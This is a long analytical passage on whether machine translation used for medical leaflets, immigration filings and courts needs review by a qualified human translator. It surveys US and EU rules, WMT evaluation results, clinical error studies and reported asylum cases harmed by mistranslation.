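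In December 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights explained these duties in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, a letter to health and social-service organisations. It repeats the regulation's definition of a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, can translate accurately and impartially, including any specialised vocabulary, and follows the profession's ethics. The definition doesn't require a medical licence, but a bilingual nurse doesn't meet it just by judging her own Korean to be good.

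The letter also covers emergencies. If an ambulance worker has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while a colleague finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable". If the crew has already given a drug, the check comes too late to prevent that, but it can still correct an allergy in the patient's record before the next dose.

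This exception for MT comes only from the letter, which states that it does not bind the public. The regulation has an emergency exception for relying on an unqualified adult or a child as an interpreter, but none for MT.

The letter is also loosely worded about when a hospital can skip review. It describes exempt texts as ones that are not critical, do not need accuracy, or are not complex, but the regulation exempts a text only if it meets all three conditions. "Do not take these tablets with milk" is neither complex nor technical, so a hospital that took the letter's "or" literally could release it unchecked, although it is plainly critical and needs to be accurate. For texts that are exempt, the Office for Civil Rights advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors, which gives patients some of the knowledge they need to make a real choice.

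If nobody reviews the leaflet, nothing in the rule prevents the ward from handing it out. The patient can complain to the hospital or to the Office for Civil Rights, whose director must then give substantial weight to the importance of the communication. Lawsuits are less promising. The National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) explains that under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older ban on national-origin discrimination by recipients of federal money, individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies can also act on unintentional discrimination. A hospital that skips review to save money probably has no discriminatory intent, so enforcement would depend largely on whether an agency is willing to act.

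### A translator's signature in immigration cases

Anyone who files a foreign-language document with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) must attach a full English translation. The regulation at 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), which EditFast quotes in *Immigration Law Editing and Proofreading Services*, requires the translator to certify that the translation is "complete and accurate" and that he or she is competent to translate from that language. The immigration courts use slightly softer wording. *Translation of documents*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the translator to sign a statement of competence and certify that the translation is true and accurate "to the best of the translator's abilities".

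Neither formula mentions machines or requires a separate reviewer. The immigration courts' rule dates from 1994, when it was safe to assume that a person had done the translation. A bilingual friend who compares a ChatGPT draft with the original and corrects it can presumably sign in good conscience. Someone who pastes a statement into an app and signs an identical certificate without reading the original cannot, because nobody has checked that the translation is accurate.

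The signer also certifies their own competence, although HHS does not accept self-certification from a hospital's bilingual staff. According to MIT's *Translations*, a page of advice for international students and scholars, applicants don't have to hire a professional, but they may not certify their own translations. The certificate therefore gives the government a named person to hold responsible for the statement, but it is much weaker evidence that this person found the errors.

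A document without a certificate does not meet the filing requirement, and the applicant bears the consequences. If the certificate is present but the translation is wrong, the case can go ahead on the wrong text. This is a serious problem for the asylum statement, because the officer or judge may have no reason to doubt a fluent, signed English translation.

These rules also do not require anyone to check translations in the other direction, such as the Korean version of a form or notice that the government gives an applicant.

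### Federal agencies and state courts

Until 2025, official advice to American agencies strongly favoured human review. Spulak quotes Justice Department guidance from 2011 that discouraged unreviewed MT "even if a disclaimer is added". A 2021 guide from a group of federal agencies recommended that a human translator proofread all vital information. Digital.gov, a government site on web publishing, advised staff in 2022 to use unreviewed MT only in very limited emergencies, to get the gist of an incoming text, and then to send the original to a competent translator.

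President Trump's order making English the official language changed the direction of policy in March 2025. In April, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on limited English proficiency, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In July, the Attorney General sent all federal agencies the memorandum *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025). It encourages agencies to consider offering services only in English where the law allows, and "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money.

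The memorandum does not define responsible use or require anyone to review a translation, but it asks agencies to translate "mission critical" information accurately and to add a note that the English version is authoritative. That note could leave a reader worse off. If he relies on a Korean translation that gives the wrong deadline, the agency can cite the English version, which he can't read. *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (Nextgov, 2025) reports that the government's own how-to resource on translation technology still advised agencies to involve a human translator.

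The memorandum leaves existing law in place, so the Section 1557 rule still binds hospitals. But the memorandum may weaken enforcement. The Justice Department announced that it would no longer rely on the Title VI regulations against unintentional discrimination and directed other agencies to do the same. It also promised new guidance for public comment within 180 days, or by January 2026. In March 2026, LEP.gov, the federal site that had carried much of the older advice, still showed the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* notice (2025) that the site was suspended until the new guidance appeared.

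Spulak's guide gives state courts stricter advice, though it has no legal force of its own. It tells courts never to use MT in the courtroom. Courts may use MT to draft forms, instructions and transcripts, but a professional legal translator must review the drafts. Outside the courtroom, staff may use MT for brief exchanges in which a mistake would do little harm. "Where is the bathroom?" is acceptable, but "Where can I file court paperwork?" calls for caution because a wrong answer could cause someone to lose a legal right. The guide also recommends training staff to recognise when to stop using MT, because simple conversations can turn complicated.

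For in-person use, Spulak recommends getting informed consent and having a professional translate the explanation, so that consent does not depend on the software being explained. Courts should also keep a record of the system's input and output. Without it, a person who complains about a spoken exchange would struggle to prove that the app caused the misunderstanding.

Spulak's guide treats human review as essential for now, given the technology of 2025, and asks courts to re-evaluate this regularly. Few courts were using MT at the time. Only one of the eleven state programme managers who answered a survey reported any use, for English captions. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, later adapted a commercial system to legal language for Spanish and Vietnamese and hired certified translators and interpreters to check its output. The State Justice Institute, which funds court projects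 and paid for Spulak's guide, credits the combination with better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases, but its short account gives no figures.

### California's two approaches

The California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024) requires a clinic, health facility or physician's practice that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed or certified health-care provider has read and reviewed are exempt. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills, according to Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024).

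An LLM that produces the Korean leaflet is arguably generating a clinical message, so AB 3030 may apply even though it is not a translation law. AB 3030 calls for a reviewer with a health-care licence or certificate, while the federal rule, Section 1557, calls for one who can translate. A professional translator could approve the leaflet under Section 1557, but the hospital would still have to give the patient AB 3030's disclaimer. A Korean-speaking doctor could remove the need for the disclaimer by reading the Korean version without comparing it with the English.

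If a doctor who reads no Korean approves a message in English and software then translates it, she has arguably not read the message that the patient receives. The exemption does not directly address this case, so a hospital that wanted to be safe would include the disclaimer.

A clinic that neither reviews the message nor discloses its use of AI breaks the law. The state's medical boards can act against physicians, and licensed facilities face enforcement under California's health code. The Medical Board of California (2024) supported the bill before it passed. But the law permits an unreviewed message if the clinic tells the patient about the AI, so it protects the patient's choice more than the accuracy of the text.

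AB 1242 would have gone much further for departments of the state's health and human services agency. As CalMatters' *AB 1242* page shows, the bill would have defined "translation" to exclude machine output unless a qualified translator "reviews and appropriately revises" it before it reaches its audience. An agency could not have counted unreviewed MT towards its duties. The bill's wording on timing is also the clearest of the American texts, since it requires review before use.

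The bill passed the Assembly but has not become law. A Senate committee held it on 13 August 2026, and although CalMatters still lists it as in progress, a bill held so late in a two-year session has very little chance of passing. Cost may have counted against it. According to a legislative analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 1242* (2025), the agency expected to spend $8 million to $10 million a year on translation and the bill's other language services. The governor vetoed a related bill that would have required health insurers in the state to use qualified translators, according to CalMatters' *AB 843* page.

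### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a system mainly by its intended use, not by whether the public sees its output. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or has a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. It does not list translation as such, so the Act does not treat all user-facing translation as high-risk, although some vendors tell customers that it does.

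The online shop's product list is therefore not high-risk. The hospital leaflet probably isn't either, because ordinary translation software is not a medical device and Annex III does not list patient information. A text can have all four high-stakes features and still fall outside the Act's legal category of "high-risk".

The asylum statement is a closer case. Annex III includes systems that help public authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. A tool that an asylum office uses to translate statements could fit that description. An app on the applicant's own phone would not, because the applicant is not acting for the authority.

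Even then, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. One of the four kinds of task that qualify is a task that prepares for an assessment. Recital 53, in the explanatory text before the articles, gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

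An asylum office could reasonably conclude from this that its translation tool is exempt, because the recital directly supports that reading and the tool does not recommend an outcome. But the recital exempts preparatory work on the grounds that it should have very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is plausible for an index of the file or a covering letter. It is much less plausible for a personal statement, where an official reads only the translation and may judge credibility from details such as dates and family relationships. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the condition about significant risk still applies. For statements, the argument against exemption seems stronger, although a provider could defend either reading until a court or regulator settles the point. The provider also makes the first judgement, since the Act allows it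 to classify its own system as exempt if it documents the reasons.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone overseeing translation who cannot read the source language would have trouble meeting that standard, though the Act does not say this explicitly.

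Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop can satisfy it if monitoring and intervention are effective. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Section 1557 is narrower but more demanding, because a translator must review each translation it covers.

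The Act also has an exemption for human review similar to California's. Under Article 50, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. It is less clear whether this rule covers a machine translation of a journalist's article.

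None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They would have begun for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, an organisation that neglects its oversight duties could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

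### Where the rules leave gaps

| Rule | Who must review | When | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 regulation | A qualified human translator | Before use by implication; afterwards in an emergency | The patient can complain, and HHS can act |
| Immigration filings | Nobody separately; a competent translator certifies | At filing | A document without a certificate does not meet the rule |
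| Justice Department memorandum | Nobody | – | No consequence |
| Spulak's court guidance | A professional legal translator | Before the court uses a draft | No direct penalty, though the court may be liable under other laws |
| AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health-care provider, if the clinic wants the exemption | Before sending | The clinic must disclose the AI and give a human contact |
| AB 1242 (not law) | A qualified translator | Before the text reaches its audience | The text would not count as a translation |
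| AI Act, high-risk uses only | Competent people, who need not approve each output | During use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Fines |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A translator who skims forty leaflets in a morning could formally comply with Section 1557. A later section covers whether required review works in practice and the moral criticism that such rules mainly provide someone to blame.

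The rules also cover only translations that institutions provide, so they don't protect a patient who uses his phone to translate an English leaflet. If review makes translation slower and more expensive, more patients may have to rely on their phones. Section 1557 guards against this by requiring hospitals to take reasonable steps to give each patient meaningful access, so a hospital can't lawfully avoid the cost of a reviewer by offering Korean-speaking patients nothing in Korean. Federal agencies have no such duty under the July 2025 memorandum, which encourages them to consider English-only services. Without unreviewed translations, their readers may get none at all, so a strict review requirement would help them only if the agency also had to provide the translation.

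## The argument from machine error

The most common argument for human review has two premises: AI translation makes errors that do serious harm, and a process that includes a qualified human makes fewer of them. If both are true, high-stakes translation needs a qualified human, at least for now. Spulak makes this argument in a guide for courts.

Whether machines now translate as well as professionals is only partly relevant to the argument, though people often test it that way. A hospital with a machine draft of its leaflet is choosing between using the draft alone and having someone review it. A reviewer who would translate the leaflet worse than the software may still notice a missing "not", and an excellent translator may overlook it at the end of a long day. The comparison with professionals does show what a hospital would lose by replacing its translators with software, and whether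 the software leaves a reviewer much to correct.

### The box in the pen

In 1960, the Israeli philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." The grammar allows "pen" to mean either a writing tool or a playpen. A human reader picks the playpen at once, because a toy box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could choose correctly only if it had a universal encyclopedia of such facts and could reason from them, and he thought the idea of building one absurd. He wanted researchers to work on a partnership between machines and human post-editors instead.

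Current LLMs usually interpret "pen" as a playpen when they have the rest of the story, because the mention of a small boy and a toy box makes that meaning much more likely. Nobody had to write down the sizes of boxes and pens, because the training text often mentions toys in playpens and very rarely mentions boxes in writing pens. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he didn't foresee that a machine could learn a usable substitute for it from text alone.

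His sentence is no longer a good test, though. Textbooks have repeated it for more than sixty years, so an LLM's training data probably contains it many times, along with the explanation. To test whether machines can handle ambiguity in general, researchers need texts that aren't in the training data.

### The parity claim of 2018

In 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched professional translators. Bilingual raters had scored translations of single sentences from news articles, with no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and the humans'.

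Two groups objected within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same translations. The translators had no clear preference on adequacy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Some errors, such as translating a name in two different ways, show only across sentences. Toral, Castilho and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and so easier to translate again. Evaluators rated the human translations higher on the sentences originally written in Chinese.

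WMT, the annual machine translation competition, now guards against both problems. The 2025 competition used only texts originally written or spoken in the source language, and supplied whole documents (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A system that does well in a recent competition has therefore passed a harder test than Microsoft's system did.

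### Where human translations rank

WMT's organisers collect new texts each year, have people judge the translations, and often include a human translation alongside the machine ones. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the MQM judgements from 2022 to 2024, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined part of the 2026 results. The following record draws on both papers and the 2025 findings.

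| Year | Language pairs with a human translation | Position of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 6 | First in 5 |
| 2024 | 3 | First in none; between 2nd and 9th |
| 2025 | 15 | In the top group in 6 |
| 2026 | 6 of the 16 recalculated | Translation from scratch first overall; post-edited translation 2nd or 8th |

At WMT in 2024, the human translation ranked second of 15 for Japanese into Chinese and eighth of 15 for English into Spanish. The two human translations for English into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. WMT's version of MQM adds 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for most minor errors. On this scale, the best system beat the human translation narrowly, by 0.13 points per segment in Chinese and by 0.43 in Spanish, which is less than one minor error for every two segments.

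The 2025 competition was larger and deliberately harder. It covered 30 language pairs, and professional annotators judged half of them. For most pairs they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100. The texts were news, social media posts, speech, fiction, dialogue and school exercises, though not every language had all of them. The organisers used software to pick news, speech and social media documents that would be difficult to translate. The human translation still reached the top group in only six of the 15 judged pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other machines in 14. Kocmi and colleagues also report that the best systems struggled with specialised terms, unusual input and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

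In 2026 the organisers changed how they used human translations in the comparison. WMT (2026) announced 23 language pairs, encouraged its translators to post-edit machine output, and planned to do without any human reference for many pairs. According to WMT, any references in its evaluation task are machine output that people have post-edited or that software has selected and reviewed. This affects automatic scores most. An edited draft keeps much of the wording of the system that wrote it, so a metric that rewards similarity to the reference will tend to favour that system and others with similar phrasing. Annotators who compare a translation with its source don't have this problem, but they have fewer independent human translations to compare with the machine output. Ten of the 16 pairs in the recalculation, including English into Korean, had none.

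In the six pairs that did have human entries, people did better than in the two previous years. Kanojia and colleagues found that translations from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. Post-edited translations came eighth when every segment counts equally and second when every document does. With the AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, however, post-edited translations had the best average rank and translations from scratch ranked in the middle.

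The human translations' first-place rank probably exaggerates their lead. Annotators judged different entries on different passages, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the ranks as merely descriptive. They also compared their own entry, which their software had assembled from the output of seven AI models, with other entries on identical passages, and this allows a rough check. The human translations from scratch beat it by 5.7 points out of 100. In the language pairs with human entries, six of the strongest machine systems beat it by an average of about 5.3 points, so people and the best machines were practically level. If every document counts equally, the margins become 11.3 and about 8.8 points. Spoken recordings carry far more weight in that version, so people may keep their lead mainly in speech. The competition supplied flawed machine-made transcripts of the recordings, but annotators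 judged the translations against the original videos.

Differences of a few points also depend on who is judging. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its latest translation models, Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. The average annotator agreed with the experts about which of two translations of the same text was better only 54.7% of the time. Averages over thousands of passages vary much less, but claims that people or machines are ahead by a point or two deserve little weight.

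### What a commissioned translation can prove

*REBEAL* claims in its subtitle that human references "Are No Longer the Best Translation". Three language pairs in 2024 are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the 2026 results point the other way. The broader 2025 results support a weaker claim, that professional translation no longer reliably beats the best machines on general texts.

The contest also favors the machines because one human translation competes with a dozen or more systems. If several systems are about as good as the translator, one of them will probably finish ahead of her by luck. A hospital has to choose its software before it knows which system will do best. The imbalance can't explain the Spanish result, where seven entries finished above the human translation, but it matters for the Chinese one, where only one did.

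*REBEAL* reports that between 19% and 87% of the segments in human references contain at least one error. Part of that range reflects how strict the annotators were. Kim and colleagues note that the two language pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors in their machine translations. In nearly all the campaigns, a single annotator judged each segment. The count also includes minor slips and matters of style, and annotators almost never marked a style error as major. A translation could therefore have errors in 87% of its segments and still draw no complaints from readers.

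Still, the organisers had commissioned these translations as a standard for judging machines, and many of them contained real mistakes. How much this reflects on careful professional work depends on how the translators worked. The two English–German references finished three places apart in 2024 and two places apart in 2022, which suggests that choosing between translators matters about as much as choosing between a translator and a good machine. The Chinese–English reference of 2023 came twelfth of 16, while the other two references that year came first.

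A reference translation shows what one supplier delivered for one test, not what a hospital would get from a translator who knows pharmacy and the second linguist ISO 17100 requires to revise the work. The rankings therefore refute the view that any professional translation is better than any machine translation, but they leave open whether a well-organised human process is better. A hospital can appeal to that possibility only if it is buying such a process. If the real alternative to software is a rushed freelancer whose work nobody revises, the references are a fair guide to what patients would receive.

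### Average quality and severe errors

All these rankings measure average quality, while the argument from machine error concerns errors that do serious harm. An average can improve while harmful errors become more common. Suppose that in 1,000 sentences a translator makes 300 minor errors and no major ones, while the software makes 50 minor errors and 20 major ones. With the MQM weights, the translator averages 0.30 penalty points per sentence and the software 0.15. The software ranks higher, although it made all the major errors. If those 20 errors fall at random, about a third of 20-sentence leaflets contain at least one.

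Even a count of major errors would not give a hospital enough information. The abbreviations "mcg" and "mg", for micrograms and milligrams, differ by one letter, but a patient who takes milligrams instead of micrograms gets a thousand times the intended dose. An annotator would mark that as one major error and might mark a wrong street name in a news story the same way. Kocmi and colleagues left out medicine and law because they chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, so a system could win at WMT every year without being tested on a medical leaflet.

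In the 2026 data, Kanojia and colleagues found 0.30 major errors per segment in translations from scratch, 0.36 in post-edited translations and 0.55 in their own machine-made entry. Post-edited translations had fewer errors overall, with 0.81 per segment compared with 1.22 in translations from scratch. The annotators didn't judge all three types on the same segments, so the differences are uncertain. But we would expect this pattern if post-editors fix most small errors and sometimes leave a fluent mistranslation in place.

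Very bad passages were also more common in the machine-made entry. Annotators scored 15.0% of its segments below 50 out of 100, compared with 10.8% for post-edited translations. This only weakly supports the argument's second premise, because the post-editors had not started from that entry. A direct test would compare the same drafts before and after a person corrected them. The section on reviewers describes a study that does this with machine-translated Wikipedia articles.

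Clinical studies are more relevant to the leaflet because their judges look for harm. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested the software on 100 sets of real discharge instructions from an emergency department, 647 sentences in all. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

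Those percentages are per sentence, and the share of documents affected is higher. The instructions averaged between six and seven sentences, so if the harmful errors were spread at random, about 12% of the Spanish documents and 42% of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in badly written documents, which would lower both figures, but a patient in 2019 still had a real chance of going home with instructions that contained a harmful error.

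In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, published two years later, Taira, Kreger and colleagues tested common emergency-department instructions in more languages. The translations kept the overall meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 82.5% in Korean and 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation turned advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would notice that something was wrong with that instruction, but would have no such reason to doubt "Take with milk."

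Both studies tested software that predates current LLMs, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a hospital would see now. Their method is still worth keeping because it counts potentially harmful sentences in real instructions separately from merely inaccurate ones. Neither study measured how many of the errors a reviewer would have caught, so even when published, they supported only the first premise.

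More recent figures from outside medicine suggest that errors of meaning have become rarer but still occur. Tencent analysed 5,000 translations of real-world material by its strongest previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them, while 21.2% omitted or added something. According to *Hy-MT3*, the new model reduces the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%. That would still be far too high for text about doses. Tencent was assessing its own product and used AI judges, and it doesn't claim that all these errors were serious.

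Automatic scores are a particularly poor guide to errors in names. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in reference translations with other names of the same kind, then scored the same machine translation against the original and altered references. A sound metric should give the translation a lower score against the altered reference. xCOMET, one of the two most robust metrics they tested, gave it a higher score in 27% of cases, and in 38% when the fewest names had changed. The test used the kinds of names found in news and fiction. If metrics are equally weak on drug names, a hospital can't rely on a rising score as evidence that its leaflets name the right drug.

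### Languages with less training data

The first premise is much stronger for some languages than for others. A model learns from existing text, and there is far more of it in Spanish or German than in Kazakh or Tibetan. On a standard test of translation between Chinese and other languages, Tencent's previous model scored about 90 out of 100 for the languages it was built for, but only 64 for a group of 64 less common ones. The new model, trained for 102 languages, scores 94 for the first group and 92 for the second. If these scores are right, developers can close most of the gap when they try to.

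There are reasons to be cautious about the new scores, which come from AI judges. In 2025, an earlier Hunyuan system ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges then placed it well below the leaders. The AI judges' scores also differ most for the languages with the least text. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, the new model scores 84 by one method in *Hy-MT3* and 70 by another. For languages with plenty of text, the two methods differ by only about three points.

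The choice of system also matters more. The smallest of Tencent's new models, which could run on a phone, scores about 86 between Chinese and common languages and 73 on less common ones. A patient who photographs his leaflet may be using a model of that size, while the hospital's translation department uses a much larger one. He is more likely than the department to get a faulty translation and less likely to have someone to check it.

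Kanojia and colleagues found an extreme failure of this kind. They had up to 26 candidate translations for each document and used software to choose the best by QE score. When they checked the 3,277 chosen translations, 154 appeared to be in the wrong language, though nine were false alarms. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. These translations were fluent, and the QE software scored them higher than correct ones. A hospital that routed Kazakh leaflets by such scores could have released a Russian text as one of its best translations.

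The researchers fixed this error by adding a program that identifies languages and penalises candidates in the wrong one, after which no document with the error got through. A Kazakh reader would also see the error at a glance, so it seems to be a good case for human review, but software could provide the extra check needed here.

The same competition does not show how machines compare with people in these languages. The six pairs with human entries were Czech–German, Chinese–Japanese, and English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. Annotators had no human translation to judge for Kazakh, Armenian or Belarusian. Good translators are also harder to find in some of these languages, so the second premise is hardest to test for the languages where the first is most plausible.

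### What is probable and what is correct

François Yvon, a French researcher in language technology, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on current error rates. A language model computes what is probable, which is not always correct. If this is a permanent feature of such models, better training can make their errors rarer but can't guarantee that a given translation is right.

A model's tendency to repeat common wording is most dangerous where the truth is unusual, and unusual instructions are often the ones that matter most. Patients take most tablets daily, for example, but they normally take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and daily doses have killed people. A model trained on many instructions to take a tablet daily has some tendency to write "daily" for methotrexate too.

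The premise that machine translation is "not always correct" is true, but it shows only that the error rate is above zero, and a hospital needs to know whether the rate is one in ten or one in a million. The model calculates the probability of each word *given the source*. If the English plainly says "once a week", the Korean for "once a week" is by far the most probable continuation, and a good system will write it. The most probable translation can be wrong when the source provides too little information, for instance because the ward has used an odd abbreviation or a scanner has blurred the word. How often that happens has to be measured.

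The usual reply is that human translation is fallible too. In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues found content that was not in the source in every set of human references they examined, typically in about 22 of every 1,000 segments. Annotators rated about half of these additions as major errors. Their software also flagged possible reversals of negation in all nine language pairs, but they had not validated that method and based no conclusions on it. If invented content were enough to rule out unreviewed machine translation, it would also rule out unreviewed human translation. ISO 17100 does make revision of human translation compulsory.

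The reply shows that human review doesn't guarantee a correct translation. It shows that a reviewer is useless only if she tends to make mistakes in the same places as the software. She may well do so here. The model's training led it to write "daily", and a tired reviewer who reads for sense may accept the word because she also knows that people take most tablets daily. She can catch this error reliably only if she compares the interval in the Korean with the interval in the English, whatever she expects to find.

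Software could make that comparison in many cases. A program could list every number, unit and interval in both texts and hold back the leaflet if the lists differ. Yvon's argument therefore gives a hospital good reason to want a check that doesn't rely on what is usual, and a qualified reviewer is one way to get it.

If the ward itself typed "daily" by mistake, the program would find that the two texts agree, and a faithful translation would pass the error on. A pharmacist who reads the leaflet could stop it because she knows how patients take methotrexate. An LLM that the hospital had asked to look for implausible doses might also flag the line, and its estimate of what is probable would then help the patient.

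## Checking a translation in a language one cannot read

Only a reviewer who reads both Korean and English can check that a Korean leaflet gives the same dosing interval as the English original. The doctor who wrote the leaflet usually reads only English, and the patient reads only Korean. Like the patient, an asylum lawyer who reads a client's statement in English translation can read the translation but not the original.

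A hospital can put the doctor in the loop by holding every translated leaflet until he approves it. He can then block a translation, but he can't tell which ones to block because he can't read the language, so his approval is not yet oversight.

Monolingual users may be unable to judge even whether a translation is fluent, though people often assume they can. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a language museum in Washington, where 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. Each visitor read her Spanish messages with English translations, rated the translations and chose which of two pictures showed the right place. In one message she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The faulty translation began "Write letters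 and signs", which pointed to a wall of handwritten notes.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every kind. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither, although native English speakers had easily spotted the clumsy wording when the researchers tried out the material. The visitors without Spanish may have expected translations to sound odd, or hesitated to criticise a text whose original they couldn't read.

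Errors also didn't significantly affect visitors' confidence in their choice of picture. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on the translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they believed it was correct. Visitors who lost points through a mistranslation started comparing the two texts, but this helped only those with good Spanish. A doctor might try harder than visitors playing a game with nothing important at stake, but that won't help if he can't read Korean.

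### Reported damage to asylum cases

The best-known case concerns a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), a US court denied her asylum because her written application didn't match her interviews. She had told interviewers she was alone during one event, but the application seemed to place other people with her. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the advocacy group Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

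The judge noticed that something was wrong but blamed the applicant rather than the software. Carpuat and colleagues cite experiments in which people talking through machine translation also misjudged whether the other person or the software had caused a misunderstanding.

Accounts of the case differ. In a May 2023 PBS broadcast (transcript on OPB), a translator describes the same change of pronoun in a translation from Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. She may have been describing a second case, or one of the accounts may have the language wrong. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* attributes the rejection of "at least one" Afghan refugee's claim in the past year to such errors.

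In another case, a Brazilian man using the pseudonym Carlos told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he could not read and spoke only Portuguese, in an article carried by TRT World and Business Day (2023). During six months of immigration detention, he filled in his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. The form that went to the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and some sentences were reversed. Samara Zuza, the Respond translator who later helped him, thinks his first attempts to get out of detention failed because of these errors, but the article doesn't give the court's reasons.

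Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes a survivor of domestic violence who reported abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers use it for their father. A literal translation would wrongly place the abuse at her workplace instead of her home, and an English reader would find nothing odd in it.

All three cases come from one organisation, and none of the accounts includes the full translation or a court's decision. They are good evidence that a small mistranslation can damage a claim, but they don't show how often this happens.

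The most widely circulated figure, 40%, has two versions. Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that one of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Rest of World quotes a Respond translator, Muhammed Yaseen, who expected at least 40% of decisions on refugees' applications to be incorrect "if we rely on machines". Neither the estimate of past problems nor the prediction of wrong decisions is a count. People are also more likely to seek Respond's help when something has gone wrong, so even an exact count of its cases would probably overstate how common the problem is among all applicants.

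Nobody has published figures on how much machine translation the US immigration system uses. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the government had told immigration officers to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media accounts. Browning (2026), in a law review article, warns that immigration lawyers can also damage their own clients' asylum claims, visa applications and deportation cases if they don't check AI translations. Johari (2026) argues that the EU's new asylum pact, in force since June 2026, leaves less time to find such errors because it speeds up the examination of claims at the border.

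The Pashto speaker knew whether she had been alone, so if someone had translated the English statement back into Pashto and read it to her, she might have heard "we" and objected.

### How back-translation hides errors

Back-translation gives the doctor a second English text to compare with his own. If the two differ in meaning, the translation, the back-translation or both contain an error. Even if they match, the translation the patient gets may still be wrong.

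Suppose a surgeon writes "Call us if there is discharge from the wound", meaning fluid, and the software translates "discharge" into Spanish as "alta", which means a patient's release from hospital. When the surgeon asks for a back-translation, the software turns "alta" into "discharge", its normal English equivalent in a hospital. He sees his original sentence and approves the Spanish version, which would baffle the patient.

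The error disappears because English has one word for both meanings. The surgeon is also unlikely to check that word, since only one of its meanings occurred to him when he wrote the sentence.

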